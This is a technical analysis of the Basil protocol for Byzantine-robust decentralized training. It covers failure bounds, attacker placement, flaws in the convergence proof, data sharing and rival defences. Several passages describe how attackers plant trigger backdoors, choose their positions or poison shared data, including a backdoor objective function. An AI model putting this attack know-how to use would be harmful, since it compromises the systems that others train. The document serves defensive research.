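For the six-node ring with two Byzantine nodes and $S = 2$, the formula gives $6 \times \frac{2}{6} \times \frac{1}{5} = 0.4$. Counting directly also gives 0.4, because the two Byzantine nodes are adjacent in six of their 15 possible placements.

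The next table shows the formula's results for 100 nodes, 33 of them Byzantine. Elkordy and colleagues give the values for $S = 10$ and $S = 15$, and the others follow from their formula.

| Models stored ($S$) | Upper bound on the probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10.7 |
| 4 | 1.04 |
| 6 | 0.093 |
| 10 | 5.3 in 10,000 |
| 15 | 4.1 in 10 million |
| 34 | 0 |

The bounds for $S = 2$ and $S = 4$ exceed 1, so they don't show whether Basil is likely to fail. An exact count for $S = 2$ shows that only about 7 in 100 million random orders keep all 33 Byzantine nodes apart, so failure is practically certain. Every run with $S = 2$ also failed in the simulations by Elkordy and colleagues. They state that the bound for $S = 6$ is below 0.09, but that figure is slightly too low.

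At larger values of $S$, the bound is close to the true probability but a little too high, because it counts long rows of Byzantine nodes more than once. For example, a row of eleven contains two rows of ten. Without this double counting, the risk at $S = 10$ is about 4 in 10,000. This is the risk for a whole training run, since the nodes draw the order only once.

The saving is much greater in large networks. With 10,000 nodes, 3,300 of them Byzantine, each node would have to store 3,301 models for full protection. If each node stores only 15, the formula gives a risk of at most 5.9 in 10,000. When the Byzantine share stays the same, each additional stored model divides the bound by about three, so $S$ needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of nodes.

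### When the attacker chooses its positions

These small probabilities depend on the Byzantine nodes being spread uniformly over the ring, which Elkordy and colleagues assume because the nodes agree on a random order. The assumption is reasonable for software bugs and failing memory chips, which occur independently of the order, but much less safe against an attacker who can choose which nodes to corrupt.

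Suppose that $S$ is 10 and that the attacker knows the order of the nodes and can corrupt 33 of them, the number of Byzantine nodes the designers planned for. If it corrupts any ten consecutive nodes, the next node receives only false models from then on. With all 33, the attacker could do this in three places. If $S$ is 34, it can't do this anywhere, because it would need to corrupt 34 consecutive nodes.

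Security research often assumes a static adversary, who must choose which nodes to corrupt before the protocol starts and can't change them later. *Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption for a system that combines models without a server. During set-up, the nodes jointly generate a random seed that determines each node's place in the network for all later operations. The adversary must therefore choose its nodes before it can know the layout.

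If Basil uses $N$ as the seed, even a static adversary can choose its positions, because anyone who knows the identifiers can compute the order before training starts and corrupt ten neighbouring nodes. If participants can pick their own identifiers, an attacker may not even have to corrupt particular nodes. A node's position depends only on its rank in the sorted list, so colluding nodes that announce their identifiers last can choose values that give them suitable ranks. Certified identities prevent this only if the authority also assigns the identifiers.

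The nodes can avoid both problems by fixing the list of identifiers first and then drawing a seed that nobody could have predicted. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov et al., 2021) describes a way to draw such a seed without a trusted party, used there to select the nodes whose gradients others will check. Each node generates a random string of bits but at first broadcasts only its hash, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the string but would expose any later change to it. Once all the hashes have arrived, the nodes reveal their strings and check them against the hashes.

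They then combine the strings bit by bit with XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of the strings have a 1 in that position. For example, 0110, 1011 and 0001 combine to 1100. One honest node is enough to make the result random, because the attackers had to commit to their strings before they saw the honest one.

The last node to reveal its string can still influence the draw, because it can work out the result before the others and refuse to reveal, which forces a new draw. Gorbunov and colleagues recommend banning any node that does this and starting again without it. On a ring with $S = 10$, an attacker could let its 33 nodes be banned one after another to try for a better order, but each new draw leaves it with fewer nodes to place. The probability bounds for all these draws add up to about 0.2%, compared with 0.053% for a single draw.

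A shared random seed doesn't protect against an attacker who corrupts nodes after the draw, and training may last long enough for that. The nodes could draw a new order every round, which would soon separate the attacker's chosen nodes, but each draw brings a new risk of an accidental gap. Over 500 rounds, the bounds on this risk at $S = 10$ add up to 0.27, which is too high if one gap can wipe out the work done so far. At $S = 15$ they add up to 0.0002, so frequent new orders would require a somewhat longer queue.

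Recent work on gossip networks shows how much attackers can gain from a well-chosen position. In *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026) trained handwritten-digit classifiers on 20 nodes, four of them Byzantine. The attackers tried to plant a backdoor that would make the model label any digit as 0 if a small white square appeared in the corner of the picture. The honest nodes used a filter called BALANCE, which accepts a neighbour's model only if it is close enough to the node's own.

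On a ring, the backdoor worked on 16.0% of the marked pictures when the attackers held the positions used in an earlier test of BALANCE. Gabrielli and Tolomei then moved the attackers to four other nodes, chosen with a score that estimates how much weight honest nodes give to Byzantine models, directly or through other nodes. With the same number of attackers, the same attack and the same filter, the backdoor worked on 82.4% of the pictures. On a random network, the rate rose from 39.2% to 99.8%.

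Gabrielli and Tolomei did not test Basil, and their figures don't carry over to it. In gossip, neighbouring attackers waste some of their influence on each other, so they generally do better to spread out, whereas on Basil's ring they must be next to each other to form a gap. The experiment still shows that a defence can look strong merely because the attackers in the test were badly placed. Elkordy and colleagues placed the attackers at random when they tested Basil with $S = 10$.

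Sinha and colleagues also place the attackers at random in their experiments, but their protection doesn't depend on random placement. Each node stores models from $2b$ predecessors, so at least $b$ of the models are honest wherever the attackers are. With $b = 33$, each node stores 66 models, almost twice as many as Basil needs for its own guarantee. The method needs the extra honest models because it averages several of them.

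### Silent and returning nodes

Phones run out of battery or lose their connection, so some nodes will drop out during training. If each node sent its model only to the next one, a single dropout would stop the ring. In Basil, each node also sends its model to nodes further along the ring, so one of them can continue the training.

Silent nodes weaken the guarantee, however. With $S = b + 1$, a node may have only one benign predecessor, and that predecessor could drop out. Elkordy and colleagues therefore have each node send its model to $b + d + 1$ successors. Here $d$ is the maximum number of nodes that may drop out, no longer the length of the model. Even if $d$ of a node's predecessors are silent, it receives $b + 1$ models, at least one of which is benign.

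Each node stores only the latest $b + 1$ models it receives, so dropouts increase the traffic but not the memory or the number of loss tests. With 33 Byzantine nodes and up to ten dropouts, each node sends its model to 44 others and still stores 34. A silent Byzantine node does not need to count towards $d$, because its silence only removes a false model.

A node that returns announces its identifier to all the others. They still know its place in the order, so its $b + d + 1$ predecessors resume sending it their models when their turns come, and it again keeps the latest $b + 1$. Elkordy and colleagues exclude nodes that were not there at the start. A new node would change $N$ and the list of identifiers, which would change the order of the whole ring.

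The paper also doesn't specify how long a node should wait for a silent predecessor. A node becomes active when its immediate predecessor's model arrives, so without a time limit it could wait forever. A node could use the extra copies to decide when to start timing. For example, once node 7 receives a model from node 5, node 6 is next, so node 7 can start a timer. If node 6's model doesn't arrive in time, node 7 takes its own turn with the models it has.

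The time limit has to be long enough for the slowest honest nodes, because a node that misses it loses its step. But a longer limit lets Byzantine nodes waste more time by staying silent. With a one-minute limit, 33 silent nodes could delay each round by up to 33 minutes.

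## 2021 to 2022: what the convergence proof shows and where it fails

With $S = b + 1$, every queue contains a benign model. A convergence proof must also show that the active node picks this model, or one just as good, and that training then reaches a low loss. Elkordy and colleagues try to prove this with two theorems. Theorem 1 ranks the models in a queue, and Theorem 2 bounds the loss after a given number of steps. Theorem 2 holds for sequential training without Byzantine nodes. Theorem 1 is meant to extend this result to Basil, but its proof contains a reversed inequality and assumes that false models have a higher loss.

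### What the proof assumes

Let $l_i(x)$ be the loss of model $x$ on a random sample of node $i$'s data, and $f_i(x)$ its average over all possible samples. The assumptions are:

- **IID data.** Every benign node therefore has the same expected loss, $f_i(x) = f(x)$.
- **Bounded noise.** The mini-batch gradient is right on average, $\mathbb{E}[g_i(x)] = \nabla f(x)$, and its variance is limited: $\mathbb{E}\lVert g_i(x) - \nabla f(x)\rVert^2 \le \sigma^2$.
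- **Smoothness.** The gradient changes only gradually as the model moves. Formally, $\lVert \nabla^2 f_i(x) \rVert \le L$, where $\nabla^2 f_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives and $L$ is the maximum curvature.
- **Convexity, for Theorem 2 only.** A straight line between two points on the graph of $f$ never passes below the graph, so $f$ has no separate valleys.

Neural networks violate the last assumption, so Theorem 2 does not cover the image classifiers in the experiments.

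### Theorem 1, line by line

Let $y_1$ be the newest benign model in the queue of node $i$, $y_2$ the next newest, and so on down to the oldest, $y_r$. Let $z$ be any false model. According to Theorem 1, if the learning rate $\eta$ is at least $1/L$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[l_i(y_1)] \le \mathbb{E}[l_i(y_2)] \le \dots \le \mathbb{E}[l_i(y_r)] < \mathbb{E}[l_i(z)]$$

The active node would then always train $y_1$, and Basil would reduce to plain SGD in which the benign nodes take turns.

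The proof compares a model $y$ with the result of one step from it, $x = y - \eta\, g_i(y)$, using the next node's loss. Taylor's theorem expands that loss around $y$, and smoothness limits the second-order term:

$$l_{i+1}(x) \le l_{i+1}(y) - \eta\, g_i(y)^{\top} g_{i+1}(y) + \frac{\eta^2 L}{2} \lVert g_i(y) \rVert^2$$

This line already needs slightly more than the stated assumption, because the curvature limit must hold for the loss on every single sample.

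The next line averages over the samples. The two nodes draw theirs independently and from the same distribution, so the product of their gradients averages to $G = \lVert \nabla f(y) \rVert^2$. The squared length of one gradient averages to at most $G + \sigma^2$. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}[l_{i+1}(x)] \le \mathbb{E}[l_{i+1}(y)] - \eta\, G + \frac{\eta^2 L}{2}\,(G + \sigma^2)$$

The term $\eta G$ is the gain from moving downhill, and the last term is the possible damage from overshooting and noise. The gain grows with $\eta$ but the damage grows with $\eta^2$, so the step is sure to help only if $\eta$ is small enough.

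Elkordy and colleagues then drop the factor of one half, which is legitimate because it only makes the bound looser. From there they conclude that the loss does not rise if $\eta \ge C/L$, with

$$C = \frac{G}{G + \sigma^2}$$

Since $C$ is never more than 1, they add that any rate of at least $1/L$ will do.

### The reversed condition

The following check is this report's own. The gain at least offsets the damage if $\eta G \ge \eta^2 L (G + \sigma^2)$. Dividing by $\eta L (G + \sigma^2)$ gives $\eta \le C/L$, the opposite of the printed condition. Restoring the factor of one half changes the limit to $\eta \le 2C/L$.

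A noiseless parabola shows that the direction of the inequality matters. If $f(x) = x^2/2$, then $L = 1$ and the gradient at $x$ is $x$. A rate of 3 satisfies the printed condition, but a step from $x = 1$ at that rate leads to $1 - 3 = -2$ and raises the loss from 0.5 to 2.

Theorem 2 requires a learning rate of at most $1/L$, so Elkordy and colleagues use $1/L$. At that rate, the corrected condition $\eta \le 2C/L$ becomes $C \ge 1/2$, which means $G \ge \sigma^2$. The ordering of the benign models is therefore guaranteed only while the squared gradient is at least as large as the noise. This may well hold early in training. Near the optimum, the gradient shrinks to zero but the noise usually remains, so the guarantee no longer holds.

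The ordering can fail there, as another one-parameter example shows. Let the loss on an example $u$ be $(x-u)^2/2$, where $u$ has mean 0 and variance 1, so that $L = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and the optimum is 0. A model at 0.5 has an expected loss of $(0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.625$. One step at rate 1 on a single example moves the model onto that example, and its expected loss on a fresh one is then $(1 + 1)/2 = 1$, so the newer model is worse on average. At a rate of 0.2, the expected loss would instead fall to 0.6. The break-even rate is 0.4, which equals $2C/L$.

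A smaller fixed learning rate only delays the problem. At a tenth of $1/L$, the ordering is guaranteed until the squared gradient norm falls below about $\sigma^2/19$.

This would do little harm if all nodes were honest, because the stored models are almost equally good near the optimum and choosing an older one wastes only a few steps. It matters more with Byzantine nodes, because a false model needs only a slightly lower measured loss to be chosen.

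Even where the ordering holds, it holds only on average over the possible steps. An unlucky mini-batch can still produce a model worse than the previous one, and a node that knew all the expected losses would then choose the older model. Basil is therefore not quite the same as sequential training among the benign nodes, even in theory.

### Theorem 2 and a worked example

Suppose that Basil did reduce to sequential training. After $K$ ring rounds with $r$ benign nodes, the model has received $T = Kr$ honest steps. At a rate of $1/L$, Theorem 2 gives

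$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T} x^s\right)\right] - f(x^*) \le \frac{L\,\lVert x^0 - x^* \rVert^2}{2T} + \frac{\sigma^2}{L}$$

where $x^0$ is the starting model, $x^s$ the model after $s$ steps and $x^*$ the best possible model.

The proof combines smoothness with convexity to bound each step:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x^{s+1})] - f(x^*) \le \frac{L}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\lVert x^s - x^* \rVert^2 - \lVert x^{s+1} - x^* \rVert^2\right] + \frac{\sigma^2}{L}$$

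Adding these inequalities over all $T$ steps cancels every distance except the first and the last. Dividing by $T$ and using convexity again gives the theorem. The cancellation requires each step to start where the previous one ended, which is why the proof needs Theorem 1.

The result has the usual form for SGD. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, prove a similar bound for a constant learning rate, also with one term that shrinks as $1/T$ and another that does not shrink. They point out that SGD at a constant learning rate does not converge to the optimum if the gradients remain noisy there.

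By the same steps, any rate $\eta$ below $1/L$ gives the bound $\lVert x^0 - x^* \rVert^2/(2\eta T) + \eta\sigma^2$ (author's calculation). With invented values of $L = 10$, $\lVert x^0 - x^* \rVert^2 = 4$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.5$, the bound is $20/T + 0.05$ at the rate $1/L = 0.1$ and $200/T + 0.005$ at the rate $0.01$.

| Ring rounds | Honest steps | Bound at rate 0.1 | Bound at rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
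| 1 | 67 | 0.349 | 2.990 |
| 10 | 670 | 0.080 | 0.304 |
| 100 | 6,700 | 0.053 | 0.035 |
| 500 | 33,500 | 0.051 | 0.011 |

At the higher rate, the last 400 rounds barely reduce the bound. At the lower rate, the bound falls slowly at first but ends about a fifth as large. Garrigos and Gower show that making the rate proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ for a planned run of $T$ steps balances the two terms, so the whole error falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$.

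Elkordy and colleagues stress that the bound improves with the number of benign nodes. Only the first term improves, because more nodes mean more steps per round. A parameter server that averages $r$ honest gradients reduces the variance to $\sigma^2/r$, and the second term with it, but takes only one step per round. If the ring lowers its learning rate to $1/(rL)$, its bound equals the server's at rate $1/L$ (again the author's calculation).

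The theorem also concerns the average of all the benign models from the whole run, which Basil never computes. Each node instead ends with its own latest model. The proof covers a benign model picked at random from the run, but it doesn't cover the last one specifically.

### What "linear convergence" means here

Elkordy and colleagues call this result linear convergence. In optimisation theory, the term means each step multiplies the error by roughly the same factor below 1, such as 0.9, so the number of correct digits grows in proportion to the number of steps. An error that falls as $1/T$ is sublinear, because each step removes a smaller share of the remaining error than the one before.

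If the error is 1 after the first step and falls as $1/T$, it reaches 0.001 at step 1,000 and 0.000001 at step 1,000,000. An error that starts at 1 and shrinks by a tenth per step reaches the same values in 66 and 132 steps. The first term in Theorem 2 falls at the slower rate, $1/T$, and the total approaches $\sigma^2/L$ rather than zero.

SGD can achieve linear convergence down to a floor if the loss is strongly convex. Garrigos and Gower prove that at a small enough constant rate $\eta$, the expected squared distance to the optimum is then at most

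$$(1 - \eta\mu)^T \lVert x^0 - x^* \rVert^2 + \frac{2\eta}{\mu}\,\sigma_*^2$$

Here $\mu$ is a lower bound on the curvature and $\sigma_*^2$ is the gradient noise at the optimum. Theorem 2 assumes only convexity, so it cannot establish this result.

### The unproved claim about false models

Theorem 1 ends with an inequality in which every false model has a higher expected loss than every benign one. None of the listed assumptions implies this. In the proof, Elkordy and colleagues write only that the Byzantine nodes send faulty models whose expected loss "is supposed to be higher". But a Byzantine node may send any vector, including one with a very low loss. The proof therefore assumes that the test separates false models from benign ones, which is the main thing a robustness theorem should establish.

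For strongly convex losses, a different argument avoids this assumption (author's derivation). Suppose a node can compute expected losses exactly. Whichever model $\bar{x}$ it picks, $f(\bar{x}) \le f(y_1)$, because $y_1$ was also in the queue. If $\bar{x}$ comes from a Byzantine node, it is at least as good by this measure as the newest honest model. One step at a rate of at most $1/L$ then brings the expected loss closer to the minimum, apart from the noise. Repeating this for $T$ honest steps gives

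$$\mathbb{E}[f(x^T)] - f(x^*) \le (1 - \eta\mu)^T \left(f(x^0) - f(x^*)\right) + \frac{\eta L \sigma^2}{2\mu}$$

This bound doesn't require any ordering of the benign models, and it applies to the latest model rather than an average. Its first term falls linearly in the usual sense. The argument is weaker under plain convexity, because an attacker could send a model that has the same loss but is much farther from the optimum, and the distances in the proof of Theorem 2 would no longer cancel.

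The convergence proof covers only the average loss on ordinary data, and it assumes that the node can measure this loss exactly, which it can't do in practice. A model with a backdoor can have a low average loss on ordinary data and still do harm.

### One mini-batch for the choice and the step

The proof uses expected losses, but a node estimates them on a single mini-batch, so a false model can score best by chance. Suppose a false model's expected loss is 0.02 higher than that of the best honest model, and the per-example difference between their losses has a standard deviation of 0.2. On a batch of 64 examples, the measured difference has a standard error of $0.2/\sqrt{64} = 0.025$, so the false model has the lower measured loss about 21% of the time (author's calculation). Each additional, different false model in the queue gives the attackers another chance.

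An attacker can exploit this noise with a near-copy of an honest model, since a small change to the parameters raises the loss only slightly, especially near the optimum. In ring experiments from 2026, described later, some false models near the benign mean won the loss test.

Attackers can also use stale models. A Byzantine node that passes on the newest honest model without training it does no damage, although this breaks the strict inequality in Theorem 1. If the node instead sends an honest model it saved a round earlier, and the receiver picks that model, training loses a full round of progress. Honest nodes can't cause this setback when all of them take part, because every honest model in the queue dates from within the last round.

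Reusing the same batch for the gradient also breaks the proof. Theorem 2 requires the sample that determines the gradient to be independent of the model, but in practice the node has just picked the model because it suits that sample. Suppose the examples are $-1$ and $1$ with equal probability, the loss is again $(x-u)^2/2$, and the queue contains models at $-0.5$ and $0.5$. If a node draws the example $1$, it picks the model at $0.5$ and computes a gradient of $-0.5$, which pushes the model away from the optimum at $0$. The true gradient is $+0.5$. If the node draws $-1$, it picks the model at $-0.5$ and also pushes it away from $0$, so the errors don't average out for a given model.

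Larger batches reduce this bias. A node could remove it by drawing a second batch for the gradient, but it would then have to evaluate the chosen model once more.

### Backdoors have a low loss by design

A backdoor has no effect until its trigger, such as the white square in Gabrielli and Tolomei's experiment, appears in the input. Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, write down what an attacker minimizes to plant one. In the notation used here, with $\ell(x; u, v)$ for the loss of model $x$ on input $u$ with correct label $v$, it is

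$$\sum_{(u,v)} \ell(x; u, v) + \kappa_0\, \ell(x; u \oplus \delta, v_t) + \kappa_1 R(x)$$

The second term trains the model to output the attacker's label $v_t$ whenever the input contains the trigger $\delta$, and $R$ penalizes anything a known filter would flag as suspicious. The first term is the ordinary loss, which is what a Basil node measures. An attacker who solves this problem well therefore also prepares the model for Basil's test, without trying to evade it.

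The attacker can also take many gradient steps per turn, while an honest node takes only one. With enough steps on clean data, a backdoored model could reach a lower loss than any honest model in the queue, and Basil would then select it. Elkordy and colleagues' experiments don't test this, because the attacks they use (Gaussian, sign-flip and hidden) are all meant to ruin the model's accuracy.

Experiments on gossip networks show that a model can be accurate on clean data and still carry a backdoor. Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, trained handwritten-digit classifiers on 60 nodes, three of them malicious. The models classified 97% of clean images correctly but gave the attacker's label to about 99% of images with the trigger. Trimming the highest and lowest values of each parameter did not stop the attack. Biswas, Boutet and colleagues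 (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, used CIFAR-10 and non-IID data on 16 nodes. A single attacker's success rate averaged over 60% across the honest nodes and over 80% at its direct neighbours.

These figures don't apply directly to Basil. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found in *DBA-DFL* that on a ring where all nodes train in parallel, a backdoor weakens with distance from the attacker, because each node averages in its own honest training. On Basil's ring, a node adopts the model it chooses without averaging, so only later training or a switch to a clean model can remove the backdoor.

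Pan and Tang model this erasure by assuming that each benign update removes a fixed share of the backdoor's remaining strength. If that share were 1% per step on Basil's ring, about half of it would remain after 67 honest steps (author's illustration). In that time, 33 attackers would each have had one turn to renew the backdoor.

Syros and colleagues stopped their attack by clipping the updates, which means shrinking any that exceed a set length. Each node set the limit for its neighbours' updates at a tenth of the limit for its own. The attack's success fell to zero and accuracy stayed at 96%. This works because every node combines its own update with those of others. A Basil node does not combine updates in this way, so it cannot use clipping to limit the attacker's share.

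A more detailed performance test would catch some attacks. *BaFFLe* (2020), a defence for federated learning, compares a new model's error rate for each class with those of recently accepted models. If a model mislabels half of the pictures in one of ten equally common classes, its overall accuracy falls by only five percentage points, but its error rate for that class rises by fifty. A backdoor that doesn't change how the model labels clean pictures would still pass. Non-IID data make any such test harder. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reports that checking accuracy failed completely on image classifiers because honest participants often submitted very inaccurate models.

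Other defences search for the hidden behaviour. Pan and Tang feed each model random inputs that the attacker cannot know in advance and look for unusually confident answers. In ARGUS, by Biswas and colleagues, a node tries to reconstruct a trigger from each model it receives. If it finds a candidate, it requests the results of the sender's other neighbours, because real triggers look alike from node to node while false alarms look random. ARGUS reduced the attack's success rate from over 70% to below 7%, and its accuracy stayed within five percentage points of that of a defence given the attackers' identities.

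In Basil, each node sends its model to its $S$ successors on the ring, which could make the same comparison if they all received the same model. But ARGUS needs enough matching reports to outvote attackers who might frame an honest node, so honest witnesses must outnumber Byzantine ones. Basil's loss test doesn't require this.

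## 2021 to 2026: when the nodes hold different kinds of data

Basil's loss test works only if a good model has a low loss at every honest node, which may not be true when the nodes hold different kinds of data. Elkordy and colleagues therefore have the nodes exchange some of their data before training. Other researchers leave the data where they are and either test a model class by class or limit how much it can change the receiver's model.

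### How a useless model passes the test

Suppose some honest nodes hold only pictures of cats and the others only pictures of ships. The loss on a picture is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. A node with cats has two models in its queue. One has just come from an honest node with ships and gives the correct label a probability of 0.60 on cats and 0.90 on ships. The other, a false model, gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 whatever the picture shows.

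| Model | Loss on cats | Loss on ships | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Always "cat" | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.52 |

The node can measure only the losses on cats, so it picks the false model. A larger mini-batch wouldn't help, because the node has no ships to put in it. Even without an attacker, the test favours models that last came from a node with the same class. The node may then pass over newer models and lose the training in them.

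In the sorted CIFAR-10 test by Elkordy and colleagues, each of the 100 nodes held 500 images of a single class. Without Byzantine nodes, Basil trained poorly and UBAR failed completely. Models trained on other classes rarely pass UBAR's loss test, so nodes learn little about those classes. In Basil, each node has to continue training from another node's model, so it still picks up some of what that model learned. Under Gaussian and sign-flip attacks, Basil also failed completely.

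### Sharing some data before training

Anonymous Cyclic Data Sharing (ACDS), the remedy that Elkordy and colleagues propose, gives every node a few pictures from all the others without naming their owners. It runs once, before training:

1. The nodes form $G$ groups of $n$ nodes, and each group forms a ring. Every node sets its sensitive data aside, draws a random sample from the rest and divides it into $H$ equal batches.
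2. In the first round, node 1 sends its first batch to node 2. Node 2 keeps a copy, adds its own first batch, shuffles all the pictures together and sends the pile to node 3. The others do the same until the pile is back at node 1.
3. In each later round, every node takes its own old batch out of the pile, copies the rest, adds its next batch, shuffles the pile and sends it on.
4. After $H$ rounds, some nodes still lack the last batches of the nodes behind them in the order. The pile therefore goes round once more. This time each node replaces its last batch with a dummy batch, for example of public pictures.
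5. Node 1 of each group sends everything its group has shared to all nodes in the other groups.

For example, in a group of four nodes with two batches each, when the second round ends, node 2 has not received the second batches of nodes 3 and 4, and node 3 has not received node 4's, so the dummy round delivers these missing batches.

In the main experiments each node shared 5% of its data, so a node received 25 pictures from each of the 99 other nodes. That is 2,475 in total, about five times as many as it had to begin with. If all nodes share correctly, a node that started with 500 pictures of cats ends up with 725 of cats and 250 of each of the nine other classes (author's calculation), so a model that always answers "cat" would now do badly in that node's test.

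### What the sharing costs

Let $Q$ be the number of bits that each node shares. Node 1 of each group has the most traffic, and Elkordy and colleagues put it at

$$C = Q\left(\frac{1}{H} + n(G+1)\right)$$

Node 1 sends one batch in the first round and $n$ batches in each of the $H$ rounds after it, which makes $Q/H + nQ$. It then sends the group's collection, $nQ$ bits, and receives a collection of the same size from each of the $G-1$ other groups. If every node can transfer $R$ bits per second, the whole procedure takes

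$$T = \frac{Q}{HR}\left[n^2(H + 0.5) + n\big(H(G-1) - 1.5\big)\right]$$

Their example has 100 nodes in four groups. Each node shares 25 of its 500 images in five batches. Each image is 24.5 kilobits, and the connection speed is 100 megabits per second. They report about 75 megabits of traffic and 11 seconds. The formulas give 77 megabits but only 4.6 seconds (author's calculation).

The formulas also count node 1's final transmission once, as if a single message could reach all 75 nodes in the other groups. If node 1 has to send each of them a separate copy, it sends about 1,150 megabits instead of 15, and this step alone takes over 11 seconds. The overhead is still small compared with the training. Elkordy and colleagues put it at 4% of the traffic for 500 rounds, counting each transmitted model once. With separate copies of both the pictures and the models, node 1's overhead is about 7%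 when $S = 10$ (author's calculation).

### What the sharing achieved

With 5% data sharing, Basil withstood the Gaussian and sign-flip attacks on CIFAR-10 and reached about 50% accuracy after 500 rounds. A ring with shared data but no filter still failed under both attacks. UBAR's accuracy stayed low even with shared data.

Basil still performed reasonably when each node shared only 0.5% of its data, or two or three pictures. At that rate, each node receives about 25 pictures of each of the other classes. Zeno also worked when its server had only a handful of examples.

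A test on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, let nodes keep part of their data private. The classes form 20 groups of five, so that "fish", for example, includes rays and sharks. The model only had to name the group. Each of 100 nodes held pictures from one group, and 20 nodes sent Gaussian noise. Basil did about as well when nodes shared pictures from only two of their five classes as when they shared from all five. Nodes still trained the model on the three classes they didn't share.

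### What the sharing risks

Elkordy and colleagues guarantee anonymity only if no nodes collude, and even then it is weak in the first round. The first batch node 2 receives must come from node 1, and any picture node 3 receives in that round must come from one of two nodes. In later rounds there are $n-1$ possible owners. Smaller batches limit what the first round reveals, but they require more rounds.

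Two colluding nodes can easily defeat the scheme if they sit on either side of an honest node. They compare the pile before and after its turn, and the new pictures are its batch. If 33 of 100 nodes collude and the order is random, about seven of the 67 honest nodes will sit between two colluders (author's calculation).

A Byzantine node can also share pictures with false labels. With 33 Byzantine nodes, a third of the pictures an honest node receives may have false labels, and the node uses them both to test models and to train. Elkordy and colleagues give no method for filtering the pictures. A Byzantine node can also alter other nodes' pictures in the pile. An owner might detect that its batch has come back incomplete, but it couldn't determine which node was responsible. Node 1 of each group is in the strongest position, because all the other groups depend on its copy. With four groups,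 the probability that at least one of these nodes is Byzantine is about 80% (author's calculation).

The experiments don't cover any of this, because their attackers change only models. In the non-IID case, Elkordy and colleagues claim robustness only against software and hardware faults, but a faulty node can corrupt images as easily as a model. Their non-IID tests also leave out the hidden attack.

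A more basic objection to ACDS is that many people choose decentralized training to keep their raw data on their own devices. ACDS may suit holiday photographs of landmarks, the example Elkordy and colleagues give, but not hospitals whose records are all sensitive.

### Bristle: one test per class

*Bristle* (Verbraeken, de Vos and Pouwelse, 2021) keeps the data private and tests each class separately. The lower layers of an image classifier detect features such as edges and shapes, and the output layer turns these features into a score for each class. Bristle takes the lower layers from a network already trained on a similar, larger dataset and freezes them. The nodes work in parallel and train and exchange only the output layer. Each class has its own parameters in that layer, so a node can adopt another model's parameters for ships but not those for cats.

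Testing every model would take too long, so a node first makes a selection by distance, with what Verbraeken and colleagues call a prioritiser. It sorts the received models into three equal groups (near, middle and far) according to their distance from its own model. It then draws from these groups in the proportions

$$(1-\epsilon)^2, \qquad 2\epsilon(1-\epsilon), \qquad \epsilon^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is a setting between 0 and 1. At the default of 0.4, 36% of the selected models are near, 48% are in the middle and 16% are far. The node keeps some distant models because they may come from honest nodes with other classes. Distance alone is a poor guide here: in one set of measurements, a false model designed to get past trimming lay between two benign ones.

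The second stage, the integrator, compares each selected model with the node's own on test pictures that the node never trains on. It computes an F1-score for every class of which the node has enough pictures. This score lies between 0 and 1 and combines two shares: how many of the pictures labelled "cat" really are cats, and how many of the cats the model found. If the received model scores lower than the node's own on a class, its parameters for that class get no weight. If it scores higher by $\Delta$, the default settings give them the weight

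$$w = r\left(\frac{10}{1 + e^{-s/100}} - 4\right), \qquad s = (10\Delta)^3$$

The factor $r$ measures general confidence in the model. It is the mean F1-score of the model's three best classes minus the standard deviation of those scores, so uneven results lower it. With $r = 1$, a class gets a weight of 1 if both models are equally good at it, and a lead of 0.5 raises the weight to 3.8. The node then replaces its own parameters for each class with the weighted average.

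The node cannot test the model on classes for which it has too few pictures, so it infers their weight from the model's results on the classes it can test. Verbraeken and colleagues acknowledge the risk that a false model can do well on those classes and badly on the rest.

Bristle was tested on handwritten digits with ten nodes, each of which held four of the ten digits. All the rules used the same frozen layers, taken from a network trained on handwritten letters, so the comparison is fair in that respect. Without attackers, Bristle reached 90% accuracy after 55 iterations and plain averaging after 65, while Krum and UBAR never reached a good accuracy. With attackers that trained on false labels, Bristle was 2.3 times as accurate as the most robust of the older rules.

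An attack designed against trimming did little harm when all nodes held the same kinds of digits, but it did considerable harm to the older rules when nodes held different kinds. Honest models differ more from each other when their data differ, so a false model is harder to tell apart from them. For the same reason, it is a serious gap that Basil was not tested against the hidden attack on non-IID data.

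Bristle needs a suitable dataset for its frozen layers, and letters are almost ideal preparation for digits. Verbraeken (2021) names this need as one of two main limitations in the preface to the thesis version, *BRISTLE*. The other is that pictures of the same class must not differ systematically from node to node.

Bristle doesn't solve the example with cats and ships either, because a model that always answers "cat" gets a perfect F1-score on a test set that contains only cats. Each node therefore needs data from several classes, but the nodes in the sorted CIFAR-10 experiment had only one class each.

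Frozen layers could still help on a ring by reducing traffic. In the classifier that Elkordy and colleagues trained, the output layer has 1,930 of the 117,706 parameters. Sending only that layer to 34 successors would use less traffic than sending the whole model to one (author's calculation).

### Clipping each neighbour's model

He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, reject no model at all. A node uses every neighbour's model but limits how far each one can pull it:

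$$x_i \leftarrow \sum_j W_{ij}\left(x_i + \mathrm{clip}(x_j - x_i)\right), \qquad \mathrm{clip}(z) = z \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert z \rVert}\right)$$

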